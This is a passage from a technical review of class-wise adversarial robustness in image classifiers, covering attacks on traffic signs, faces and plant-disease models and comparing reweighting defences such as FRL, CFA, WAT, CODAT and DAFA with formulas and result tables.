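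The attacker can then choose only within the class. A malware author can choose which family of malware to modify, and someone trying to fool a face-recognition system can use a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. Robust accuracy for each of these subtypes would be more useful to the defender than an average over the whole class.

### Traffic signs

Attackers have more control over traffic signs than over most objects on the road. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a 2023 survey, points out that attackers can print an altered sign and put it in place of the real one. Cars read signs only by camera, so other sensors can't correct a mistake.

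*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) showed that attacks on a chosen sign can work. A camouflage pattern on a stop sign made a classifier read it as "speed limit 80" in 80% of stationary conditions. When the researchers drove past the sign, the attack worked 87.5% of the time. The test used only stop signs, so it doesn't show whether they are weaker than other signs.

The results also depend heavily on the network. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) tested attacks on stop signs and 30 km/h signs against several classifiers. Small networks designed for traffic sign classification were the easiest to fool, while two general-purpose networks, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, resisted the attacks.

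Adversarial training can make traffic-sign classifiers much more robust than CIFAR-10 networks. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019), it raised accuracy under a seven-step attack with a budget of 8 levels from 33.8% to 81.7%. The paper's table gives only one average for each attack strength, so it doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by choosing the class. If every sign were equally robust, the attacker would gain nothing. If one type of sign made up a sixth of the test set and failed every time, while the others failed 2% of the time, the average error would still be about 18.3%, but choosing that sign would multiply the attacker's success rate by about 5.5, the most possible with that average.

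The best evidence from real cars comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 on the roof of a parking garage, driving at 5 mph towards signs with printed patches meant to hide them from the car. They reproduced three published attacks and computed each on two substitute models, which gave six attacks per car and sign. Each was repeated in three runs:

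| Sign | Cars that read it | Combinations tested | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 25 mph speed limit | 3 | 18 | 0 |

Both successful attacks worked in all three runs, and both were against the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

The two successes in the table, both against stop signs, are too few to show that stop signs are the weaker class. If the successes had fallen at random among the 30 combinations, both would have involved stop signs about 15% of the time. The substitute models for the two signs also learned from different datasets, so the attacks on stop signs may have been better.

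Wang and colleagues suggest that the success rate is low partly because cars keep detected signs in memory. Three of the four cars still had a sign in memory a minute after detecting it for one second, and dropped it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. When they took this into account, some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with full access to the model. Differences between signs could matter more when an attack has to keep working, as in the example where all three attempts had to succeed. But memory doesn't explain which car was vulnerable, because the car that the two attacks worked on had this memory, and all six attacks failed on the one car without it.

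A car also has to recognise a type of sign before an attacker can target that class. According to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), most commercial systems at the time recognised only speed signs. Two of the four cars in Wang and colleagues' study still didn't recognise stop signs.

### Faces

Nanda and colleagues measured robustness for groups of people as well as for classes. One of their datasets was UTKFace, a collection of about 23,700 face photographs labelled by race, gender and age, on which they trained networks to predict one of five age groups. To estimate d(x), the distance from a photograph x to the nearest decision boundary, they used two attacks that look for the smallest change that alters the prediction. They also computed a lower bound on the distance by randomised smoothing. For a group P and a budget τ, their measure of bias is

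$$RB(P,\tau) = \Big|\Pr\left[d(x)>\tau \mid x \in P,\ \hat{y}=y\right] - \Pr\left[d(x)>\tau \mid x \notin P,\ \hat{y}=y\right]\Big|$$

where ŷ is the prediction and y the true class. The condition ŷ = y restricts the comparison to photographs that the network first classified correctly.

Photographs of people labelled "black" and of people aged 40 to 60 were less robust than the rest in every network. Photographs of people labelled "asian" and of children up to 15 were more robust. Results for ages 15 to 25 and over 60 varied between networks. On Adience, another face dataset, robustness hardly differed by gender. The networks were trained in the ordinary way, so the study doesn't show how adversarial training would affect these gaps.

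The age results give another example of an attacker who can't choose the class. A child trying to pass an online age check has to use a photograph of a child, and children were a strong class in these networks.

*Two-Face* (2021) audited commercial face-recognition services by using filters to add noise to photographs and comparing accuracy for Black and white men and women. On the original photographs, the gap in gender-detection accuracy between the best and worst groups was at most 3 points for every service. With one filter, the gap for Microsoft's service reached 36.25 points. Another filter widened the gap to as much as 17.5 points, for Face++, but hardly changed overall accuracy, so an operator watching only the average would have missed the change. But in age prediction, where the gaps were already at least 10 points on the original photographs, noise reduced the gap for Face++ by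 almost 11 points.

### Diseased leaves

Plant disease is one of the few applied settings with published attack results for each class. In *AgroPatch AutoStrike for adversarial patch attacks on plant disease detection models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added small patches to photographs of cassava leaves that the models had classified correctly. Attack success rates by class ranged from 13.6% for mosaic disease to 89.8% for healthy leaves.

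Mosaic disease makes up 61% of the test set, so an average over all pictures mostly reflects the class that is hardest to attack. If the attacked pictures had the same mix of classes as the test set, the attack's average success rate was at most 43%, less than half the rate for healthy leaves.

Unequal training data probably explains part of this gap, though it doesn't explain the gaps on CIFAR-10. Mosaic disease had 10,527 training pictures and healthy leaves had 2,061. But unequal data can't explain the whole gap, because bacterial blight had only 869 pictures and the classifier was still harder to fool on it than on healthy leaves.

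Wu and colleagues designed their attack to put more effort into the classes that resist it, which raises the average success rate. An attacker who could choose the class wouldn't need to do that and could simply put patches on healthy plants. But making a healthy plant look diseased may only cause unnecessary treatment, while hiding mosaic disease could let it spread. Attacking mosaic disease would therefore do more harm if each error on it were more than 6.6 times as harmful as an error on a healthy plant.

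## Does giving weak classes more weight in training protect them?

Giving weak classes more weight only partly protects them. On CIFAR-10, the best methods of this kind raise the weakest class's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from about 20% to a little over 30%, so attacks on that class still succeed nearly 70% of the time. Each method sets, class by class, how much the class counts in the loss, how large a perturbation the network trains against, or how often the network sees the class.

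### Adaptive loss weights

Benz and colleagues tried the simplest version in their 2020 study of class-wise robustness. They multiplied the loss on each class c by a weight γ_c, which started at 1. After every epoch, they compared the class's accuracy τ_c with the overall accuracy ζ and moved the weight by a fixed step:

$$\gamma_c \leftarrow \gamma_c + \begin{cases} 0.05 & \text{if } \tau_c \le \zeta \\ -0.05 & \text{if } \tau_c > \zeta \end{cases}$$

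In an adversarially trained ResNet56, giving weak classes more weight reduced the gap between average robust accuracy and that of the weakest class, cats, from more than 30 points to about 15. Robust accuracy on cats rose by about 7 points. The rest of the reduction came from a fall in average robust accuracy from 48.8% to 40.2%.

The rule may explain the size of that loss. It lowers the weight of every class that is even slightly above average, and it sets no lower limit on the weight. A class that stays above average for 20 epochs reaches a weight of zero. If the weight then became negative, the network would learn to misclassify that class.

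*WAT* (Li and Liu, 2023) tested the same rule with TRADES and AutoAttack and found a similar result. Worst-class robust accuracy rose from 21.7% to 29.2%, while the average fell from 48.6% to 40.3%.

### Fair Robust Learning

Xu and colleagues wanted to limit how far any class could fall behind. Their method, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), minimises the total error under two constraints for every class i:

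$$R_{\text{nat}}(f,i) - R_{\text{nat}}(f) \le \tau_1, \qquad R_{\text{bdy}}(f,i) - R_{\text{bdy}}(f) \le \tau_2$$

The class's natural error may exceed the average by at most τ₁, and its boundary error by at most τ₂. Xu and colleagues set both limits at 5 or 7 percentage points. The training works as follows:

1. Start from a network that is already robust.
2. Measure each class's natural and boundary error on 300 held-out pictures per class.
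3. Where an error breaks its limit, raise the weight on that error in proportion to the excess.
4. Train with the new weights, then return to the second step.

Reweighting worked for natural error but hardly at all for boundary error. When Xu and colleagues gave the boundary error of deer up to 4.5 times the weight of other classes, it fell, but the natural error of deer rose. They therefore added a second tool, which trains the network against larger perturbations of the weak class:

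$$\varepsilon_i \leftarrow \varepsilon_i \exp\left(\alpha\left(R_{\text{bdy}}(f,i) - \tau_2\right)\right)$$

They capped the budget at 16/255, twice the usual value. (As printed, the formula leaves out the average, so it would enlarge the budget of every class whose boundary error is above τ₂.)

The results on CIFAR-10 under PGD, with both limits at 5 points, were:

| Training | Natural error, average / worst | Boundary error, average / worst | Robust error, average / worst |
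|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's method | 15.5% / 33.8% | 40.9% / 55.9% | 56.4% / 82.7% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 19.6% / 39.1% | 29.9% / 49.5% | 49.3% / 77.6% |
| FRL, new weights only | 16.0% / 22.5% | 41.6% / 54.2% | 57.6% / 73.3% |
| FRL, larger budgets only | 16.9% / 24.9% | 35.0% / 50.6% | 51.9% / 75.5% |
| FRL, both | 17.0% / 26.8% | 35.7% / 44.5% | 52.7% / 69.5% |

The combination gives the lowest worst-class robust error, but it doesn't meet its constraints on the test set. The worst natural error is 9.8 points above the average and the worst boundary error is 8.8 points above, though the limit for each was 5 points.

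FRL's effect on average robustness depends on the baseline. Compared with Mądry's method, FRL lowers average robust error by 3.7 points. But FRL borrows its penalty on boundary error from TRADES, and compared with TRADES at β = 6, it raises average robust error by 3.4 points while lowering the worst class's error by 8.1.

Later tests with AutoAttack agree with the second comparison. Wei and colleagues, Li and Liu, and *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* each retrained FRL and measured a robust accuracy of 25% to 26% on the worst class and about 46% on average. In the same tests, TRADES had 22% to 25% on the worst class and 48% to 50% on average.

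### Smaller budgets for weak classes

Wei and colleagues change the budgets in the opposite direction in their method, CFA (class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training). Before designing it, they trained eight networks by Mądry's method with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and attacked them all at 8/255. Around epochs 101 to 120, when the networks were most robust, training budgets above 8/255 made the strong classes more robust but birds, cats and deer less robust. By epochs 181 to 200, larger budgets helped every class.

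They attribute this to overfitting. Late in adversarial training, a network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training pictures while its robustness on new pictures declines. A larger budget slows that decline. FRL's larger budgets would then protect weak classes from overfitting without raising the best robustness those classes can reach.

CFA therefore gives a weak class a smaller budget. If the network classified a share t_k of class k's training pictures correctly under attack in the last epoch, the next budget is

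$$\varepsilon_k = (\lambda + t_k)\,\varepsilon$$

For Mądry's method, λ is 0.5, so a class at 30% trains against a budget of 6.4/255 and a class at 80% against 10.4/255. The rule corrects itself, because a budget that is too small raises t_k, which enlarges the budget again. With TRADES, CFA sets the penalty weight β the same way, so training on a weak class puts more emphasis on classifying clean pictures correctly.

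CFA's last component deals with unstable training. In the epochs with the best average robustness, worst-class robust accuracy often changed by nearly 10 points from one epoch to the next, while the average moved by less than 1 point. A common remedy is to keep a running average of the network's parameters. CFA does this too, but leaves out any epoch in which the weakest class falls below 20% on held-out images.

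Wei and colleagues tested the components separately on TRADES, using AutoAttack:

| Training | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.3% | 21.7% |
| With class-wise budgets and β | 49.2% | 23.8% |
| With ordinary parameter averaging | 49.7% | 24.2% |
| With CFA's selective averaging | 49.4% | 25.1% |
| With all of CFA | 50.1% | 26.5% |

Ordinary parameter averaging, which treats all classes the same, accounts for 2.5 of the 4.8 points that CFA gained on the weakest class and 1.4 of the 1.8 points it gained on average. The class-wise parts of CFA add about 2 points for the weakest class.

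### Training against the worst mixture of classes

The methods so far correct ordinary adversarial training when a class falls behind. Another group puts the class-choosing attacker into the objective itself. Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, describe an attacker who picks the class as well as the perturbation. The defender's problem then has three layers:

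$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{p}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, \mathbb{E}_{x \mid y=k}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, k)\right]$$

The innermost maximum is the usual attack on a picture. The middle maximum is taken over the shares p_k, which add up to 1. These shares have the same role as q_k in the formula for an attack's success rate, and the loss is again highest when the weakest class has a share of 1.

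Training only on whichever class is weakest at each moment would work badly, since the network could lose its robustness on all the others. The methods differ mainly in how they keep the class weights p from shifting entirely to a single class.

**WAT**, or worst-class adversarial training, uses an algorithm called Hedge. At the end of each epoch, Li and Liu measure each class's loss on held-out pictures. The weight of class k in epoch t depends on the sum of all its earlier losses:

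$$w_k^t = \frac{\exp\left(\eta \sum_{i<t} L_k^i\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\eta \sum_{i<t} L_j^i\right)}$$

Suppose that η is 0.1 and that the loss on cats is 0.5 higher than the loss on automobiles in every epoch. Cats then have 2.7 times the weight of automobiles after 20 epochs and 20 times the weight after 60. A class whose loss stays higher therefore gets more and more weight. WAT also gives the average over all classes its own weight.

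**CFOL**, or class focused online learning, changes how often the network sees each class. Pethick and colleagues draw a class at random at each step, then draw a training picture from that class. They learn the loss of only that one class, so they divide it by the probability of having drawn the class, which makes the estimate correct on average. Half of the draws ignore the learned weights and treat all classes equally. On CIFAR-10, every class thus has a share between 5% and 55%. The extra computation is negligible. (The published update has a minus sign that would favour the easy classes. It must be a slip, because the paper's own plot shows the hardest classes drawn most often.)

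**FAAL** and **CODAT** limit how far p may move from equal shares. According to *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, which introduced CODAT (class optimal distribution adversarial training), FAAL measures that distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and finds the weights with a convex optimisation solver. CODAT uses the χ² divergence instead, because the worst mixture then has an explicit formula. If R_k is the loss on class k under attack, R̄ is the average over classes and V is the variance across them, the weights are

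$$p_k = \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{V}}\,\left(R_k - \bar{R}\right)\right)$$

Substituting these weights into the objective gives R̄ + √(ηV), so CODAT minimises the average loss plus a penalty on the spread between classes. It needs no separate step to update the weights.

If the robust errors of Xu and colleagues' first network are used in place of the losses, η = 0.5 would give cats 22% of the weight and automobiles 0.5%. Above an η of about 0.55, the weight of automobiles would be negative, and the objective would improve if the network did worse on them. The published theorem doesn't rule out a negative weight, and neither does the paper's report that η is typically below 1.

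The class losses are also noisy, because CODAT computes them within each batch of 128 pictures. A batch has about 13 pictures per class on CIFAR-10, but only 1.3 on average on CIFAR-100, so there the variance across classes mostly reflects differences between individual pictures.

### What the guarantees cover

All three methods whose results are reported here come with theorems, but none of the theorems guarantees that a trained network will protect its weakest class.

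CFOL's guarantee applies to the loss on training pictures, averaged over several versions of the network saved at random moments. It assumes that the network makes at most C errors in T training steps, whichever classes it sees. The bound on the worst class's error contains the term 6C/T. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if the network errs in fewer than one step in six. Pethick and colleagues put the average error in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at almost one half, which would make that term alone about 3.

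Li and Liu prove two results for WAT. The first bounds

$$\max_k \min_t L_k(f^t)$$

where f^t is the network after epoch t. The minimum comes inside the maximum, so each class may use its own best epoch. Suppose that one saved network has a loss of 0.2 on cats and 0.9 on deer, and another has the reverse. The quantity in the theorem is 0.2, although both networks have a class with a loss of 0.9.

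Their second result does apply to a single network. With high probability, the worst-class loss on new pictures is at most the worst-class loss on training pictures plus two terms. One measures how easily the type of network can fit random labels, and is likely to be large for a deep network. The other is

$$3B\sqrt{\frac{K \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for n training pictures, losses between 0 and B, and a failure probability of δ. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, B = 1 and δ = 5%, this comes to 0.058. The same term for the average loss would be 0.018, because each class has only a tenth of the data. Li and Liu remark that the result doesn't apply to earlier methods, but the theorem holds for every network of the given type, however someone trained it. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer WAT, except that WAT tries to make the training loss of the worst class small.

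CODAT's theorem finds the worst mixture for a fixed network. It leaves open whether training then finds a good network for that mixture.

### Weighting hard pictures instead of classes

A defender could also ignore class labels and concentrate training on hard pictures. The available comparisons suggest that this doesn't help weak classes much, although it should if most hard pictures belong to them.

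Pethick and colleagues tested focused online learning (FOL), on which they modelled CFOL. FOL gives more weight to individual training pictures with a high loss. Its worst-class robust accuracy under PGD was 23.7%, compared with 23.5% for ordinary adversarial training and 32.0% for CFOL. Wei and colleagues tested FAT, which adapts the strength of the attack to each picture. Its worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 17.2%, about 3 points lower than with Mądry's method.

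One possible reason is that every class has some hard pictures, so weighting pictures individually gives some of the extra weight to unusual trucks rather than to cats. Weighting by class also averages over thousands of pictures, which makes the weights steadier.

### Results side by side

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a test budget of 8/255. Li and Liu's WideResNet-34-10 is larger than the other networks. Benz and colleagues don't state their attack settings, and their worst-class figures are estimates from the reported shortfalls.

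| Method | Tested by | Network | Attack | Baseline | Average, before and after | Worst class, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive weights | Benz and colleagues | ResNet56 | Not stated | Adversarial training | 48.8% to 40.2% | About 18% to 25% |
| Adaptive weights | Li and Liu | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | TRADES | 48.6% to 40.3% | 21.7% to 29.2% |
| FRL | Xu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | PGD | Mądry's method | 43.6% to 47.3% | 17.3% to 30.5% |
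| FRL | Wei and colleagues | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | TRADES | 48.3% to 45.9% | 21.7% to 25.4% |
| CFA | Wei and colleagues | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | TRADES | 48.3% to 50.1% | 21.7% to 26.5% |
| CFOL | Pethick and colleagues | ResNet-18 | PGD | Mądry's method | 51.4% to 50.1% | 23.5% to 32.0% |
| CFOL | *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | Mądry's method | 47.0% to 43.0% | 18.8% to 22.1% |
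| WAT | Li and Liu | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | TRADES | 48.6% to 46.0% | 21.7% to 30.1% |
| WAT | Li and Liu | WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | TRADES | 51.2% to 49.1% | 20.9% to 30.7% |
| CODAT | *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | Mądry's method | 47.0% to 46.6% | 18.8% to 32.3% |

Rows from different papers aren't directly comparable. Training time and the rule for choosing which saved version of a network to use differ between papers, and the weakest class's accuracy is sensitive to both. For Mądry's method, the weakest class's robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 12.6% in Pethick and colleagues' test, 18.8% in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* and 20.1% in Wei and colleagues' test. That range is as large as many of the gains in the table.

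CFOL's gain is the least certain. Over three training runs, Pethick and colleagues measured a worst-class robust accuracy of 30.8% under PGD, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Under AutoAttack, they found an improvement from 12.6% to 20.7%, but *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* found a gain of only 3.3 points. The same paper found a gain of 10.3 points under PGD, so most of CFOL's apparent protection disappeared under the stronger attack, while WAT and CODAT kept most of their gains.

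### Does average robustness have to fall?

Benz and colleagues suspected that it is hard to protect classes equally without losing some overall performance, and Li and Liu also describe a trade-off. Wei and colleagues argue that a defender can make protection more equal and improve overall performance at the same time. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the baselines they used and in how large a gain they sought.

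CFA raises both average and worst-class robust accuracy, even compared with TRADES with ordinary parameter averaging, by 0.4 and 2.3 points respectively. Pethick and colleagues also saw both rise on STL-10, where CFOL increased average robust accuracy from 36.9% to 37.6% and worst-class robust accuracy from 5.9% to 12.3%. So the weakest class can improve moderately without lowering average robust accuracy.

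Larger gains usually have a price, which Li and Liu's tests of WAT show best. They varied η, which sets how quickly the weights react to a weak class, and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Training | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.6% | 21.7% |
| WAT, η = 0.01 | 47.7% | 22.6% |
| WAT, η = 0.05 | 47.1% | 28.1% |
| WAT, η = 0.1 | 46.0% | 30.1% |
| WAT, η = 0.5 | 44.0% | 31.1% |

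Going from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the weakest class's robustness by 5.5 points and lowers the average by 0.6. The last step raises the weakest class by 1 point and lowers the average by 2. Oddly, average robustness is already a point lower in WAT's first row, where the weights barely change. Part of WAT's loss in average robustness may therefore come from something other than the weighting, such as the pictures it holds out of training or chance differences between runs.

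The flattening of the curve suggests that both causes discussed earlier contribute. More weight seems to undo the weakness caused by minimising the average, but not the weakness caused by resembling other classes. With CFOL, the robust accuracy of cats and deer rose to about the level of birds and dogs. Raising the accuracy of the weakest class any further means improving four similar animals at once.

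Whether the gain for the weakest class justifies the average loss depends on how many attackers choose that class. Suppose that some attackers always pick the weakest class, the others pick at random, and every error does equal harm. In Li and Liu's main test, WAT with η = 0.1 gained 8.4 points for the weakest class and lost 2.6 on average. It therefore reduces the total number of successful attacks if more than 24% of attacks deliberately target the weakest class. The threshold is 53% for Benz and colleagues' adaptive weights and 67% for the last step in the table, from η = 0.1 to 0.5.

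The papers prefer to sum up the exchange in a single score. Li and Liu take the relative gain of the worst class and subtract the relative loss of the average:

$$\rho = \frac{W' - W}{W} - \frac{A - A'}{A}$$

where W and A are the worst-class and average accuracy before the change, and W′ and A′ are the values after it. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* proposes a "fairness elasticity coefficient", which is simply e to the power of ρ and so always ranks methods in the same order.

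Both scores are misleading when the weakest class starts near zero. On CIFAR-100, CFOL raised worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 1% to 2%, which is a gain of one image because each class has 100 test images. The average fell from 22.2% to 20.7%. CFOL's coefficient was still 2.55, higher than CODAT's 2.03 for a gain of 13.5 points on CIFAR-10.

In that comparison, none of the methods gave the weakest CIFAR-100 class any real protection. Its robust accuracy was 1% with WAT and FRL and 2% with CFOL and CODAT, so an attacker who picks that class succeeds at least 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the methods reduced the advantage an attacker gains by choosing the weakest class. That choice multiplied AutoAttack's success rate by 1.53 against Mądry's method and by 1.27 against CODAT.

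## Does training against specific confusions between classes protect them?

Training that accounts for which classes a network confuses can protect the weakest class about as well as the best weighting methods, while reducing average robustness much less. With DAFA, the best-supported of these defences, the robust accuracy of the weakest CIFAR-10 class rose from 21% to 31% under a strong attack, and the average fell by less than a point. An attacker who picks that class still succeeds about 70% of the time. Another method, BAT, did almost as well under PGD but worse than plain TRADES under the stronger attack.

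### Easing the training on one neighbour

Removing dogs from the training data had made many attacked cat pictures robust, but a real classifier usually has to keep all its classes. Tian and colleagues therefore tried something milder. They trained with TRADES and lowered β from 6 to 0.5 for pictures of dogs, leaving it at 6 for the other nine classes. The network then has much less reason to keep predicting "dog" in the whole neighbourhood of each dog picture, so the boundary between the two classes can move towards the dogs. Under Temperature-PGD, robust accuracy changed as follows:

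| | β = 6 for dogs | β = 0.5 for dogs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 26.2% | 33.6% | +7.4 points |
| Dog | 43.0% | 34.1% | −8.9 points |
| Lower of the two | 26.2% | 33.6% | +7.4 points |
| Sum of the two | 69.2 | 67.7 | −1.5 points |

If the other eight classes stay the same, the exchange lowers average robust accuracy over all ten by only 0.15 points. By the calculation used earlier for WAT, the exchange reduces the number of successful attacks if more than 2% of attacks deliberately target the weakest class.

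But there is little left to gain from this pair. Cats and dogs now have almost the same robust accuracy, so reducing it any further for dogs would make them the weakest class. Deer and birds were only slightly more robust before the change, at 35.6% and 36.7%. The other close pairs that Tian and colleagues name, automobile with truck and airplane with ship, are already robust classes.

### Changing the background

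Their other defence changes the picture instead of the network. When they sorted the attacked cat pictures by the network's confidence in "cat", the most robust ones turned out to have plain white backgrounds. The white backgrounds described earlier raised robust accuracy on cats to 40.3%, and combining them with the adjusted training raised it to 43.5%. The table shows how the network classified the 1,000 attacked cats:

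| Prediction | Original pictures | White background | White background and adjusted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 262 | 403 | 435 |
| Dog | 254 | 136 | 84 |
| Frog | 139 | 116 | 111 |
| Deer | 113 | 80 | 72 |
| Bird | 82 | 72 | 80 |
| Airplane | 34 | 76 | 93 |
| Truck | 33 | 50 | 56 |
| Automobile, horse or ship | 83 | 67 | 69 |

Errors towards "dog" fell by two thirds. Errors towards "airplane" nearly tripled, possibly because airplanes also tend to have plain backgrounds.

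This isn't a usable defence yet. Tian and colleagues whitened the background only in pictures of cats, but a real system wouldn't know in advance which pictures show cats. It would have to whiten every picture, and the test doesn't show how that would affect the other nine classes. If a white background makes the network more likely to predict "cat" whatever the picture shows, the network would misclassify more dogs and deer as cats. The system would also need a second program to identify the background, and an attacker could try to fool that program too.

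### Similarity or spread?

Both defences assume that cats are weak because they resemble other classes. In the two-cloud model of Xu and colleagues, the harder class is weak instead because it is more spread out. *DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared the two explanations.

Two networks were trained with TRADES, each on five CIFAR-10 classes. Cat was the least robust class when the other four were birds, deer, dogs and horses, but the most robust when they were airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks. Both networks used the same cat pictures, so the variety among those pictures can't explain the difference.

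Removing whole groups of classes gives a similar result. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, trained networks by Mądry's method on different subsets of CIFAR-10 and tested them with PGD:

| Training classes | Average robust error | Worst-class robust error |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 52.9% | 81.2% |
| Without bird, cat, deer and dog | 35.7% | 49.3% |
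| Without automobile, frog, ship and truck | 57.9% | 80.5% |

The fall in the second row is unsurprising, since that row leaves out the weak classes. In the third row, removing four strong classes hardly helped the weakest one, even though the four included frog, the second most common wrong answer for attacked cats in Tian and colleagues' test.

Lee and colleagues also extended the two-cloud model to let the distance between the centres vary. They proved that the error of the more spread-out class and the gap in error between the classes both shrink as the centres move apart. In the earlier two-dimensional example, increasing the distance by 50% cuts the gap in robust error from 1.6 points to 0.06. Spread therefore matters mainly when the classes are close together, so the two explanations partly depend on each other.

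Finally, they measured the spread within classes and the distance between them in a TRADES network, using the outputs of its second-to-last layer. Classes that were farther from the others on average had higher robust accuracy, but spread showed no such relation. This is weaker evidence than the five-class test because it rests on ten classes and the distances come from the same network whose errors they are meant to explain. If the network confuses cats with dogs, the two classes are close together in its outputs almost by definition.

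### DAFA

If a weak class's errors come mostly from confusion with similar classes, reducing that confusion is the best way to recover its robustness. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with three classes, represented as equally spread clouds of points in a row, with the middle cloud close to one neighbour and far from the other.

Suppose each class has a spread of one unit, and the middle class is 3 units from its near neighbour and 5 from its distant one. With each boundary halfway between two centres, the middle class loses 6.7% of its examples to the near neighbour and 0.6% to the distant one. Moving the near boundary far enough to reduce the middle class's error by half a percentage point raises the near neighbour's error by 0.53 points. The same reduction at the distant boundary raises the distant neighbour's error by about 1.8 points, and only about 0.1 points of the middle class's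 error remain to be removed there.

DAFA, or distance-aware fair adversarial training, applies this idea as follows:

1. Train with TRADES for 70 epochs.
2. For attacked pictures of each class i, compute the average probability p_i(j) that the network gives to class j.
3. Compare the classes in pairs. The class with the lower p_i(i) is the harder one. Move weight to it from the easier class, in proportion to the probability that the network gives the easier class on pictures of the harder one.
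4. Train for another 40 epochs with the new weights.

For class i, this gives the weight

$$W_i = 1 + \lambda\left(\sum_{j\ \text{easier}} p_i(j)\,p_j(j) \;-\; \sum_{j\ \text{harder}} p_j(i)\,p_i(i)\right)$$

where λ sets the size of the changes. The weight enters the TRADES loss twice, once as a multiplier on the clean loss and once as a multiplier on the perturbation budget:

$$W_y\,L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le W_y\varepsilon} \mathcal{K}\left(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+\delta)\right)$$

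Tian and colleagues' TRADES test gives an example, if shares of attacked pictures replace the probabilities. The network classified 25.4% of attacked cats as "dog" and had a robust accuracy of 43.0% on dogs, so 0.254 × 0.430 = 0.11 of the dogs' weight would move to cats. Only 0.01 would move from ships. With λ = 1, the weight of cats would rise to 1.36, with about four fifths of the increase coming from the other five animals. The network would then train against perturbations of up to 10.9/255 on cats.

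Lee and colleagues tested DAFA and four earlier methods with Adaptive AutoAttack, a strong attack that picks better starting points and gives up early on pictures that look hard to attack. Most of the figures are averages over 15 networks, five saved versions from each of three training runs. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was:

| Training | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.8% | 21.3% ± 1.2 |
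| With FRL | 44.7% | 25.8% ± 1.1 |
| With CFA | 50.8% | 27.6% ± 0.0 |
| With BAT | 45.9% | 17.8% ± 1.1 |
| With WAT | 46.3% | 28.6% ± 1.3 |
| With DAFA | 49.1% | 30.5% ± 1.0 |

DAFA's gain of 9.2 points over TRADES is far larger than the variation between networks. Its 2-point lead over WAT is less certain, but WAT loses much more robustness to attacks that don't deliberately target the weakest class. DAFA reduces the number of successful attacks if more than 8% of all attacks deliberately target that class, and the threshold for WAT in this comparison is 33%.

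CFA's higher average robustness comes largely from parameter averaging. In CFA's training setup, TRADES with ordinary parameter averaging reached 50.6% robustness on average and 22.2% on the weakest class. Adding DAFA raised the weakest class to 30.0% and left the average at 50.6%.

The comparison doesn't show how much of DAFA's advantage comes from using similarity, because FRL and WAT differ from DAFA in other ways, including how often they update the weights. An experiment could isolate the effect by keeping the weight of cats at 1.36 and taking the extra 0.36 evenly from the other nine classes.

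DAFA reaches a ceiling too. As λ rises, the weakest class first gains and then loses:

| λ | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.5% | 26.1% ± 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 49.1% | 30.5% ± 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 48.4% | 32.0% ± 0.9 |
| 2.0 | 47.4% | 29.3% ± 1.6 |

As with cats and dogs, the fall at λ = 2 probably occurs because the neighbouring classes lose so much accuracy that one of them becomes the weakest. A larger network allows slightly higher worst-class robust accuracy. With a WideResNet-28, DAFA raised it from 26.2% to 34.2%.

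On harder datasets the gains are small. The weakest STL-10 class rose from 7.7% to 10.7%, but the average fell from 31.4% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-100 the weakest class rose from 1.3% ± 0.9 to 2.3% ± 0.5. That is a gain of one picture out of 100, about as large as the reported variation.

### Larger or smaller budgets?

DAFA gives weak classes larger budgets in training, while CFA gives them smaller ones. Lee and colleagues tested DAFA's loss weights and budgets separately, with both TRADES and Mądry's method. Worst-class robust accuracy was:

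| Training | TRADES | Mądry's method |
|---|---|---|
| Without DAFA | 21.3% | 18.3% |
| Loss weights only | 28.1% | 25.5% |
| Budgets only | 23.6% | 15.2% |
| Both | 30.5% | 21.8% |

Most of the protection comes from the loss weights. Larger budgets add a little protection with TRADES but reduce it with Mądry's method, where they also lower the weakest class's clean accuracy from 64.6% to 54.9%.

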